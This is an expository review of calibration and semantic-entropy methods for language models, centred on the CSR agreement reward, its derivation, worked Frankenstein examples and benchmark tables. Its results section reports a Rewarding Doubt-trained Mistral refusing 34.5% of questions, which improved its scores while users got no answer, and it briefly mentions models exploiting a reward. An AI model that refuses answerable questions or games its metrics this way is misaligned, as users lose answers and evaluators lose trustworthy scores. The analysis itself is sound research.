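Kuhn and colleagues reported AUROC rather than the Brier score because the Brier score would require the total probability of all the ways to word the right answer. That total can be estimated by counting the share of sampled answers that fall in the same meaning cluster. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used these shares to test whether models are calibrated over meanings without being trained to be.

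Their definition starts from a function B that assigns every answer to a class. B could put all wordings of "Paris" in one class, or it could sort answers by some other property, such as their first letter. For each question, the model's prediction is its most probable class, and its semantic confidence is that class's probability, which the largest cluster's share estimates. The prediction is right if the reference answer belongs to the same class. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if, for every c,

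P(top class is right, given that its probability is c) = c.

A model can satisfy this condition for one choice of B and fail it for another. The paper calls calibration relative to a choice of classes "B-calibration". Its main claim is only about the top class, since calibration of the whole distribution over answers is a much stronger requirement and is not expected to hold.

**Why next-token training could produce calibrated confidence.** A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text, which does not measure meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue in three steps that low loss nevertheless leads to calibrated confidence in the meanings of answers.

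The first is a theorem. Take all questions on which the top class has probability c, and suppose it is right on a fraction a of them. Multiply the probability of every wording in that class by e^t, then rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss changes by

log(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t.

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, so a small negative t reduces the loss if the model is overconfident (c > a), and a small positive t reduces it if the model is underconfident (c < a). If c equals a, any nonzero t increases the loss. For example, if the top class has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time, the best adjustment lowers its probability to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with t depending on c, can reduce its loss.

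The second step is the assumption that training a base model makes any simple change that would lower its loss.

The third step is to determine when the adjustment is simple. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token. To do that, it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up at "Paris", both at the start and as it writes the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small additional calculation produces the adjusted token probabilities. They don't prove that models learn this calculation in training, and they call the whole chain of steps a conjectured mechanism.

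The mechanism implies a prediction that is testable without reference answers. A base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among meanings, even if it can't identify the correct one.

Nakkiran and colleagues evaluated base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). For each question, they sampled 50 answers and compared the largest cluster's share of them with whether that cluster's answer was correct. The study included more than 650 evaluations of up to 10,000 questions each. They measured calibration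 with a smoothed version of ECE and reported the results mostly as plots.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as much larger ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. So a small model can get most questions wrong and still have cluster shares that match its success rate.

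Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Such models differ from base models in many ways, so a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B is more informative. The base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were both better calibrated than the third, which was trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule.

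Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the damage to "RL instruction-tuning" in the 2025 text, but refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the abstract on the ICLR conference site. The broader wording fits the evidence better because DPO doesn't sample and score rollouts during training as GRPO does, and the three-way comparison didn't include a model trained with a correctness reward. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with such a reward, but it doesn't rule it out.

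Chain-of-thought also worsened calibration on the mathematics datasets. Base models that were calibrated without chain-of-thought became underconfident with it. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples because some chains of reasoning led to wrong answers. Instruction-tuned models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

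Sampling several chains of reasoning can uncover disagreement between their answers that token probabilities don't show, because the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the answer token at the end of any one chain.

To test the mechanism directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers in each of the three answer styles. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The add-on predicted worst for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's answers in sentences. These results support the mechanism's prediction, but they cover 15 combinations of model and style from one model family and one dataset.

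Yu and colleagues use the label "Base" for models without their added training, but all of these models are instruction-tuned. They therefore belong to the group in which Nakkiran and colleagues often found overconfidence, and the favorable results for base models do not apply to them.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement among samples shows that a model's answer is stable, but not that it is true. After training with a correctness reward, Yu and colleagues' Llama attributed the vulgarity quotation to George Carlin in all 16 samples. The samples form a single cluster with zero entropy, so the wrong answer gets a confidence of 1.000.

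Farquhar and colleagues accordingly claim only to detect confabulations, by which they mean wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their method doesn't address mistakes that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time. The errors in their tests included such mistakes, yet semantic entropy still ranked answers better than the alternatives, which suggests that confabulations made up a large part of those errors.

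How common unanimous errors are depends on the model and the questions. If a model's cluster shares are calibrated on a dataset, its unanimous answers on that dataset are almost always right. The base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments were calibrated in this sense, so they can't have made many unanimous errors. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, where a model may have learned the popular wrong answer from its training text.

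Semantic entropy can also be high when a model knows the subject well. If a user asks for the name of a French river, a knowledgeable model may answer the Seine, the Loire or the Rhône. Three equally common answers give a confidence of 0.33, although all are right. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the answers themselves. Statisticians distinguish this from epistemic uncertainty, which is caused by missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say their analysis does not separate the two.

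In some tasks, the goal is to produce responses with different meanings. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) has a model choose keywords with high randomness before it writes a response, so that repeated responses differ in substance. The paper measures success on chat responses and comments on news articles by semantic entropy, where higher is better as long as quality does not drop.

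Even a factual question can have several acceptable answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering treated these as different meanings, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Exp(−SE) is therefore most useful as a confidence score for questions that have one right answer at one level of detail.

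The last drawback is the computation needed to sample and compare the answers. Because the clustering compares a new answer only with the first answer in each cluster, 16 answers need 15 comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 120 if they all differ. Kuhn and colleagues used a relatively small model for the comparisons and considered the computation this took minor compared with generating the answers.

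Sampling many answers can use fewer tokens than generating one long response, provided the answers are short. With an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, Yu and colleagues needed an average of 202 tokens per question for the prompt and 16 answers. A single response from the RLCR-trained version, with its reasoning and written analysis, took 641. Sampling would use more tokens if each answer included a long chain of reasoning.

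Using fewer samples saves money but makes the estimate noisier. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.11 with 16 samples and 0.06 with 50. On HotpotQA, the AUROC of the untrained Llama's semantic entropy rose from 0.69 with 8 samples to 0.74 with 32.

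## How does a reward for agreement in meaning work?

Semantic entropy (SE) is a useful confidence score only if a model's answers agree more when they are right than when they are wrong. CSR trains for this pattern by having the model answer each question several times, then rewarding right answers for agreeing in meaning with the other answers and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. The model never states a confidence, so after training, a user samples several answers and computes exp(−SE), as they would for a model trained without CSR.

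Yu and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the accompanying paragraphs, so it had to recall each answer. They prompted it for a short, direct answer with no explanation and generated eight rollouts per question. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was the equivalence judge. It compared each rollout with the reference to check correctness and with the other rollouts to check agreement.

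### From cross-entropy to a count of matches

Take one rollout in a group of K. Let Q be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let sᵢ be 1 if it means the same as sibling i and 0 if it doesn't. The reward starts from binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving probability a to an event whose outcome is b:

CE(a, b) = −b log a − (1 − b) log(1 − a).

Yu and colleagues use agreement as the prediction and correctness as the outcome. The calibration reward is the negative of the average penalty over the K − 1 siblings:

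r = −(1/(K − 1)) Σ CE(sᵢ, Q).

Since sᵢ is either 0 or 1, a mismatch would contribute log 0, which is negative infinity. The reward therefore uses a small constant ε in place of 0 and 1 − ε in place of 1. Each sibling then contributes log(1 − ε) if sᵢ equals Q and log ε if it does not. With ε = 0.01, for example, a match contributes −0.01 and a mismatch −4.61.

Only the number of matches can now vary. Write p̂ for the agreement rate, the share of siblings that mean the same as this rollout. If the rollout is right, the matches are the siblings that agree with it, a share of p̂. If it is wrong, they are the siblings that disagree, a share of 1 − p̂. The reward is therefore

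r = log ε + log((1 − ε)/ε) × (share of matches).

Subtracting the constant log ε and dividing by the constant log((1 − ε)/ε) leaves the normalized reward that CSR uses in training:

p̂ if the rollout is right,

1 − p̂ if it is wrong.

The full reward is the correctness reward plus the agreement reward weighted by λ, so a correct rollout receives 1 + λp̂ and an incorrect one receives λ(1 − p̂).

The normalized reward is derived from cross-entropy, but it is not a proper scoring rule. It equals 1 − |Q − p̂|, so it penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, not the squared difference. As a result, the expected reward is highest with full agreement on answers that are probably right and no agreement on answers that are probably wrong. An answer that is right 70% of the time, for example, earns the most at 100% agreement, not at 70%. CSR therefore trains discrimination directly,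 and any match between agreement and accuracy has to come about indirectly.

An early version of the paper obscured this by replacing each sᵢ with the average agreement before taking the logarithm. That approximation gives log p̂ for a right rollout and log(1 − p̂) for a wrong one, the same proper score that Rewarding Doubt uses. The current version gives the exact, linear form.

### A group of eight

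Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" in eight rollouts. Three name Mary Shelley in different words, three name Percy Shelley, one names Lord Byron and one names John Polidori. Each rollout has seven siblings, and λ is 1.

| Rollouts | Agreement rate | Calibration reward | Total reward | Minus group mean | Correctness reward alone, minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × Mary Shelley (right) | 2/7 | 0.286 | 1.286 | +0.286 | +0.625 |
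| 3 × Percy Shelley (wrong) | 2/7 | 0.714 | 0.714 | −0.286 | −0.375 |
| Lord Byron, John Polidori (wrong) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.375 |

The mean total reward is exactly 1. Under the correctness reward alone, all five wrong rollouts get the same negative advantage. With CSR, only the three that repeat each other get a negative advantage. The two isolated guesses get zero advantage, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

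GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.25 for CSR's total rewards and 0.48 for the correctness rewards. An answer naming Mary Shelley gets an advantage of +1.15 with CSR and +1.29 with correctness alone, so CSR reinforces the right answer almost as strongly. The advantage for Percy Shelley changes more, from −0.77 with correctness alone to −1.15 with CSR.

CSR also updates the model on some groups where a correctness reward would not. Suppose seven rollouts attribute the vulgarity quotation to George Carlin and the eighth to Oscar Wilde. All eight are wrong, so the correctness reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. The calibration reward is 1/7 for each Carlin rollout and 1 for the Wilde rollout, which produces advantages of −0.38 and +2.65. The update makes a wrong answer more likely only because it differs from the most common one. CSR does not discourage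 a mistake that every rollout makes, however. If all eight name Carlin, each earns a calibration reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model is not updated.

The same rule applies to abstentions, which count as wrong answers. If only one of the eight rollouts is "I don't know", it receives the full calibration reward because it differs from the others. If all eight are "I don't know", and the judge treats them as having the same meaning, each receives nothing. A model therefore gets more reward for eight different guesses than for eight abstentions. Yu and colleagues found that their CSR-trained models almost never abstained, even though Llama had abstained in 12.6% of its HotpotQA rollouts before CSR training.

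### Why agreement alone is not enough

Averaging the normalized reward over a group shows what it encourages overall. Let α be the share of rollouts that are right, and let p̄(right) and p̄(wrong) be the average agreement rates of the right and wrong rollouts. The right rollouts contribute their agreement rates and the wrong ones contribute one minus theirs, so the group's average is

α p̄(right) + (1 − α)(1 − p̄(wrong)).

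This is Proposition 1 of the paper, except for the two constants that normalization removes. For the *Frankenstein* group, it gives 0.375 × 0.286 + 0.625 × 0.829 = 0.625.

When almost every rollout is wrong, the second term dominates, and the model maximizes it by giving answers with different meanings. The first term dominates when almost every rollout is right, and the model maximizes it by repeating one answer. Neither case directly rewards the model for correcting a wrong answer. Eight wrong answers with eight different meanings earn an average reward of 1, the same as eight right answers that agree.

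Suppose a wrong rollout shares its meaning with n of its seven siblings, and m other siblings are right. The wrong rollout earns 1 − n/7. If it had been right, it would have earned at most m/7. Since n + m is at most 7, m/7 can never exceed 1 − n/7. Under the agreement reward alone, switching to the right answer therefore never raises a rollout's reward and usually lowers it. If one of the Percy Shelley rollouts had named Mary Shelley instead, its calibration reward would have fallen from 0.714 to 0.429.

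Yu and colleagues describe the worst case, in which one of eight rollouts is right and the other seven are each wrong in a different way. No two rollouts agree, so the right one gets a reward of 0 and each wrong one gets 1. After normalization, the right rollout has an advantage of −2.65, and the update pushes the model away from it. Their experiments support this, since accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% when they trained with the calibration reward alone.

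### How much weight agreement gets

Adding the correctness reward changes the worst case. The lone right rollout now earns 1 and each isolated wrong one earns λ, so the right answer ranks first as long as λ is below 1. Such lone right answers are most common early in training, when accuracy is low. Yu and colleagues therefore start with a weight of 0.8 and raise it to 1.2 along an S-shaped curve:

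λ(t) = 0.8 + 0.4 σ(10(t/T − 0.5)),

where t is the training step, T is the total of 2,500 steps, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight barely moves at first. It is 0.83 a quarter of the way through, 1 at the halfway point and 1.17 at three quarters.

In the *Frankenstein* group, raising the weight mainly changes the update's effect on the isolated guesses. At a weight of 0.8, their reward is 0.075 below the group's mean, and at 1.2 it is 0.075 above, so the update makes Byron and Polidori slightly more likely late in training. Above a weight of 1, isolated wrong answers can earn a higher reward than a lone right one.

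The best range depends on the model. For Qwen3-14B, a larger model, Yu and colleagues reduced the weights to between 0.5 and 0.7, because the original range lowered ECE further but also lowered accuracy. The shape of the curve seems to matter less, since constant, linear and S-shaped schedules showed only small differences in the early version of the paper.

### Why the rewards are added before normalization

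A designer could separate the two goals by computing ordinary GRPO advantages from correctness and adding a calibration term to the training loss. Yu and colleagues explain why this would generally produce different updates.

In CSR, the advantage of a rollout is

A = (correctness + λ × calibration)/σ(total),

where each reward has its group mean subtracted and σ(total) is the standard deviation of the combined reward. In the separate design, the trainer divides correctness by its own standard deviation, σ(correct), and adds calibration with a fixed weight γ. For a given group, the two updates generally point in the same direction only if γ = λ/σ(correct).

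No fixed γ satisfies this for every question, because σ(correct) depends on how many rollouts are right. It is 0.33 when one of eight is right and 0.50 when four are. With λ = 1, γ would have to be 3.0 for the first question and 2.0 for the second. Even with the matching γ, the two updates would differ in size, which changes how much each question counts when the trainer combines several questions.

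When every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness rewards are all zero, so the combined reward is just λ times the calibration reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ, and the lone Oscar Wilde rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 whether λ is 1.2 or 0.1. The schedule for λ therefore controls the balance between correctness and agreement in mixed groups, but has practically no influence on all-wrong groups. With a separate term, a small γ would keep the updates from all-wrong groups small.

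Such groups are probably common in this training, since Qwen2.5-7B answered only about 24% of these questions correctly. Yu and colleagues recommend choosing questions that the model gets right on some rollouts and wrong on others, because the reward can't otherwise distinguish agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. Their comparison with a separate term is purely mathematical, so it shows that the two designs differ but not which one trains better.

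### What the judging costs

CSR needs no extra rollouts, because GRPO already samples a group for every question. The added computation comes from the judge. Eight rollouts require 8 comparisons with the reference and 8 × 7/2 = 28 comparisons with each other, since each verdict applies to both rollouts in a pair. That makes 36 calls per question and up to 360,000 for the full training set. When Yu and colleagues timed a training run with Llama-3.1-8B, judging took 33.2% of the total time.

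The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. A group of 32, the size Damani and colleagues used for RLCR, would need 528 calls per question. A word-overlap test can replace the judge for the pairwise comparisons, but quality drops somewhat when right answers share few words.

Clustering for semantic entropy needs fewer comparisons, but using every pair means the training reward does not have to force answers into clusters when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. For example, a judge might accept "Shelley" as equivalent to both "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley" while treating those two as different. Clustering would have to put "Shelley" with one or the other, whereas the agreement rate counts both matches.

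### Semantic entropy as a guide to training

Other methods use semantic entropy during reinforcement learning to improve accuracy, without trying to make it a better confidence score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes SENT, a method that uses semantic entropy to order the training questions.

Before training, SENT samples eight responses to each mathematics problem from the initial model, groups them by final answer and computes the semantic entropy. It sorts the problems from low to high entropy and trains in two stages, starting with the low-entropy half, but keeps the plain correctness reward. This order is meant to keep the model from narrowing too early to a few ways of responding, which often happens in training on correctness. For the same reason, SENT penalizes changes to tokens the model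 is already nearly certain about.

The gain over plain GRPO overstates how much the ordering helps. On six mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 37.9% before training, 35.4% after plain GRPO, and 42.1% after GRPO with ordered questions, so part of the gain only made up for damage that plain GRPO had done. With the token penalties alone, accuracy reached 43.3%. Adding the two-stage order raised that to 43.8%, while an order with three stages lowered it to 42.3%.

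Low entropy also doesn't always mean that a question is easy. A model that always names George Carlin has zero entropy on the vulgarity question, so SENT's ordering would place that question among the easiest.

Semantic entropy can also determine how much the model learns from each question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute correctness advantages as usual in *SEED-GRPO*, then multiply them by a factor that shrinks as the answers to a question become more scattered. They argue that scattered answers indicate a problem beyond the model's current ability, where a large update could make training unstable. Every rollout for a question gets the same factor, so the method treats a common wrong answer the same as a rare one.

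A third approach rewards agreement without checking correctness. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduces EMPO, which trains a model to reduce its semantic entropy on questions without reference answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes each rollout's reward as the probability of its semantic cluster. EMPO skips questions whose entropy is very low or very high, partly to prevent the model from exploiting the reward.

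The table applies these rules to the *Frankenstein* group. It shows each reward minus the group mean, before any division by the standard deviation, and assumes a SEED-GRPO factor of 0.7. SENT has the same values as correctness alone because it changes only the point in training at which the model sees the question.

| Rollouts | Correctness alone, or SENT | SEED-GRPO | EMPO | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
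| 3 × Mary Shelley (right) | +0.625 | +0.438 | +0.063 | +0.286 |
| 3 × Percy Shelley (wrong) | −0.375 | −0.263 | +0.063 | −0.286 |
| Lord Byron, John Polidori (wrong) | −0.375 | −0.263 | −0.188 | 0 |

EMPO rewards the answer "Percy Shelley" as much as "Mary Shelley" because each appears in three rollouts. It can improve accuracy only where the model's most common answers are usually right.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, criticize methods that reduce updates on high-entropy questions, mainly because entropy is computed without regard to reward. If all eight *Frankenstein* rollouts had been wrong but had still divided 3, 3, 1 and 1, the entropy would have been identical, yet a correctness reward would have provided no training signal. Scattered answers often include both right and wrong ones, and a correctness reward provides the most training signal on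 such mixed groups, so shrinking their updates can discard useful signal. This objection does not apply to CSR, whose calibration reward depends on whether each rollout is right.

Zhang and colleagues also object that entropy ignores how far apart the answers are. A solution with one arithmetic slip and a solution that misreads the whole problem both count as different from the right answer. On two reading-comprehension datasets, they found that measures based on the distance between answers tracked the variability of training updates better than entropy did. CSR shares this limitation because its judge returns only "same" or "different". A rollout that gets a date wrong by one year gets the same reward for differing from the other rollouts as one that is wrong by a century.

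## How well has the agreement reward worked?

The agreement reward pushes a model to repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones, but its formula doesn't guarantee that the resulting confidence will match accuracy. To test whether it does, Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on the 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then gave each model 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. One set came from a separate part of HotpotQA, and the others came from TriviaQA, MSMARCO and NQ-Open. People originally typed the MSMARCO and NQ-Open questions into search engines. The main comparison was closed-book, so the models had to answer from memory.

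The table compares five versions of each model, with results averaged over the four datasets. For the untrained, correctness-trained and CSR models, confidence is exp(−SE) over 16 sampled answers. For Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, it is the confidence score included in a single answer.

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
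| None | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness reward | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

CSR had the best average ECE and AUROC for every model. Across the three models, it lowered ECE from 0.21 to 0.12 and raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84, while correctness training barely changed either. CSR had the lowest ECE in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the highest AUROC in ten.

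Calibration improved most on the kind of question used in training. Relative to the untrained models, CSR cut ECE by 64% on HotpotQA and by 31% on the other datasets. The 31% figure depends heavily on Qwen, whose ECE on those datasets fell by 55%, compared with 15% for Llama and 22% for Mistral. MSMARCO was the hardest dataset to calibrate. With CSR, ECE there was about 0.16 for Llama and Qwen and 0.25 for Mistral, and every version of Qwen was overconfident when its confidence was highest.

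Rewarding Doubt nearly matched CSR on Mistral, but the Mistral model trained with it refused to answer 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a refusal with a stated confidence of zero is scored as a perfectly predicted mistake, which improves ECE and AUROC even though the user gets no answer.

Most of CSR's improvement came early in training. On HotpotQA, Qwen's ECE fell from about 0.29 after 1,000 training questions to 0.13 after 4,000, and then by only about 0.01 more by the end. Yu and colleagues suggest that 4,000 to 6,000 questions may be enough for a task of similar difficulty, although they base this on a single training run.

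### What happened to the misattributed quotation

For the vulgarity quotation, Llama named George Carlin in all 16 samples after correctness training, which gives a confidence of 1.000. After CSR, it named Carlin five times, H. L. Mencken twice and nine other people once each. These eleven clusters give a confidence of 0.113.

CSR did not help Llama find the right answer, Justice Harlan, which is missing from all 16 samples. It only made it possible to detect, by sampling repeatedly, that the model lacked the answer. A user who asks once still sees a single name with no warning.

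The stated-confidence methods signaled errors less clearly on this question. The model trained with Rewarding Doubt answered Carlin with 70% confidence, and the RLCR model answered Oscar Wilde with 62%. The RLCR model also gave 62% for its correct answer about *The Smurfs*, so its confidence didn't distinguish the wrong answer from the correct one.

Another example question asks for a memorial park in North Omaha with a baseball park. Correctness-trained Llama gave wrong answers that fell into four clusters, and its confidence was 0.313. CSR-trained Llama's answers fell into eleven clusters, including "Bubbling Springs Memorial Park", and its confidence was 0.105. Rewarding Doubt did well here because it gave its wrong answer with 0% confidence. Yu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples do not show how often each pattern occurs.

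### The cost in accuracy

On HotpotQA, training with the correctness reward raised accuracy by an average of 32.1% across the three models, relative to their untrained versions. CSR raised it by 22.7%, about 70% as much. On the other datasets, average accuracy changed little, rising by 0.3% with the correctness reward and falling by 1.1% with CSR.

The 70% figure doesn't hold for every model. Between the 1,000-question and 10,000-question checkpoints, correctness training raised Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA from about 24% to 26%, while CSR left it near 24%. Almost all of CSR's benefit for Qwen was better-calibrated confidence.

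### Other ways of computing confidence

CSR could have improved only the score used to test it. To check this, Yu and colleagues computed confidence from the same sampled answers in four other ways.

One was their version of Semantic Density. The other three come from a method called SIMBA UQ and compare answers by word overlap, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The simplest averages the overlap between answers. A Bayesian version estimates the probability that an answer is right from its overlaps with the others. The last is a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which also uses the answer's token probabilities. The Bayesian version and the random forest must be fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.

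The table shows averages over the three models and four datasets.

| Source of confidence | ECE, untrained | ECE, CSR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.759 | 0.836 |
| Semantic Density | 0.229 | 0.132 | 0.758 | 0.837 |
| Average word overlap | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.713 | 0.778 |
| Bayesian word overlap | 0.240 | 0.175 | 0.712 | 0.772 |
| Fitted classifier | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.701 | 0.774 |

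CSR improved every average, so the training changed the answers themselves in a way that shows up in several scores. CSR beat both the untrained and the correctness-trained model in 87 of 96 combinations of model, dataset and measure. Six of the nine exceptions involved Mistral.

In the last row, the untrained models with the fitted classifier had an ECE of 0.061, about half of what CSR achieved with semantic entropy. A developer who has enough marked answers and cares only about ECE may therefore not need reinforcement learning. However, the classifier did not improve discrimination. Its AUROC on the untrained models was 0.701, lower than semantic entropy's 0.759. CSR's higher AUROC is therefore stronger evidence for the method than its lower ECE, which is consistent with a reward that trains discrimination directly.

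### Refusing the least confident answers

People often use confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Yu and colleagues used AURAC, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, to measure how well this works. They ranked the questions by confidence, rejected those with the lowest confidence, and computed accuracy on the rest. AURAC averages that accuracy over all rejection rates. It depends on both accuracy and ranking, so it shows whether CSR's better ranking makes up for its loss of accuracy.

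Average AURAC was higher with CSR than with the correctness reward for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. The scores were 0.636 with CSR and 0.622 with the correctness reward for Llama, 0.555 and 0.507 for Qwen, and 0.639 and 0.599 for Mistral. A second measure, AUGRC, is the share of all questions on which the system accepts a wrong answer, again averaged over rejection rates. For Llama, it was practically the same with CSR (0.210) as with the correctness reward (0.212).

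Mistral trained with Rewarding Doubt scored 0.489 on AURAC, well below the untrained model's 0.576. Its refusals had improved its ECE and AUROC, but they left it with fewer right answers to accept.

### Larger models

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. CSR again had the lowest average ECE and the highest AUROC on every dataset.

| Training | 14B accuracy | 14B ECE | 14B AUROC | 32B accuracy | 32B ECE | 32B AUROC |
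|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 0.273 | 0.759 | 41.5% | 0.196 | 0.802 |
| Correctness reward | 40.9% | 0.277 | 0.763 | 43.6% | 0.187 | 0.806 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 38.7% | 0.250 | 0.744 | 43.3% | 0.146 | 0.725 |
| RLCR | 44.1% | 0.344 | 0.746 | 46.0% | 0.407 | 0.716 |
| CSR | 40.5% | 0.149 | 0.827 | 43.1% | 0.130 | 0.831 |

The AUROC gain over the untrained version was 0.029 for the 32B model and 0.068 for the 14B model. Two models are too few to show that the benefit shrinks with model size, especially since Yu and colleagues gave agreement less weight when they trained the 14B model. On NQ-Open, replacing the correctness reward with CSR barely changed the 32B model's AUROC, from 0.782 to 0.784. Rewarding Doubt had a lower ECE than CSR on both NQ-Open and MSMARCO.

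RLCR gave the most accurate answers and the worst calibration. It was the only method that used the models' built-in reasoning mode, because its output format requires written reasoning. The difference in accuracy is therefore not due to the choice of reward alone.

### With source passages

The closed-book test favors a method that lowers confidence on wrong answers, because the models get most HotpotQA questions wrong. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B HotpotQA's paragraphs during both training and testing and let it reason before answering. They also tested it on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two other datasets whose questions require combining facts.

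| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.075 | 0.141 | 0.713 |
| Correctness reward | 77.7% | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.780 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 68.6% | 0.078 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| RLCR | 69.7% | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.710 |
| CSR | 76.9% | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.789 |

CSR still has the best averages, but its lead over the correctness reward is smaller, with an ECE of 0.0852 against 0.0937 and an AUROC less than 0.01 higher. Yu and colleagues say the lead shrank because there was little error left to remove. The untrained model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.075 with the paragraphs and 0.305 without them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the untrained model was less well calibrated, Rewarding Doubt had a lower ECE than CSR (0.098 against 0.140) and a slightly higher AUROC.

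When the model is given documents to read, the correctness reward accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Many practical systems work this way, so this experiment is probably a better guide to them than the closed-book results.

### Is the comparison fair?

The fairest comparison is between CSR and the correctness reward. Both models were trained on the same questions with verdicts from the same judge, and both had confidence computed from 16 samples. The comparison with stated confidence is harder to interpret because those methods used only one answer per question.

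Extra samples can improve stated confidence a great deal. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on mathematics tasks, the average AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.71 with the fewest samples to 0.81 with the most. Agreement among answers reached 0.79, and a combination of the two reached 0.88. The 0.10 increase for stated confidence is larger than CSR's average lead of 0.06 over Rewarding Doubt in the main comparison. The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't show that Rewarding Doubt would catch up with more samples.

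*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement across several sampled answers with the average of ten stated confidence ratings, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement correlated better with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, the differences were within the margin of error.

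Damani and colleagues also combine several RLCR responses through a vote weighted by each response's stated confidence. They report that this improved accuracy and calibration. Yu and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

The CSR paper's main argument on this point is that CSR uses fewer tokens. For Qwen, one RLCR response used more than three times as many tokens as all 16 CSR answers together. For Llama and Mistral, RLCR used 15% to 18% more than CSR. These counts leave out the judge's comparisons. The argument also doesn't apply to Rewarding Doubt, which produced one short answer and used fewer tokens than CSR on Llama and Mistral. A test with several Rewarding Doubt answers per question would be computationally feasible and informative.

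The definition of a right answer also differs between the two groups. With 16 samples, a question counts as right for AUROC only if at least half of the samples are right. If exp(−SE) is below 0.18, no cluster can contain half of the samples, so the question almost automatically counts as wrong. CSR pushes wrong answers into this range, as it did for both the quotation and the Omaha park. A single answer with low stated confidence, by contrast, can still be right. This difference makes a high AUROC easier to reach for every model scored by semantic entropy, especially one that scatters its answers widely.

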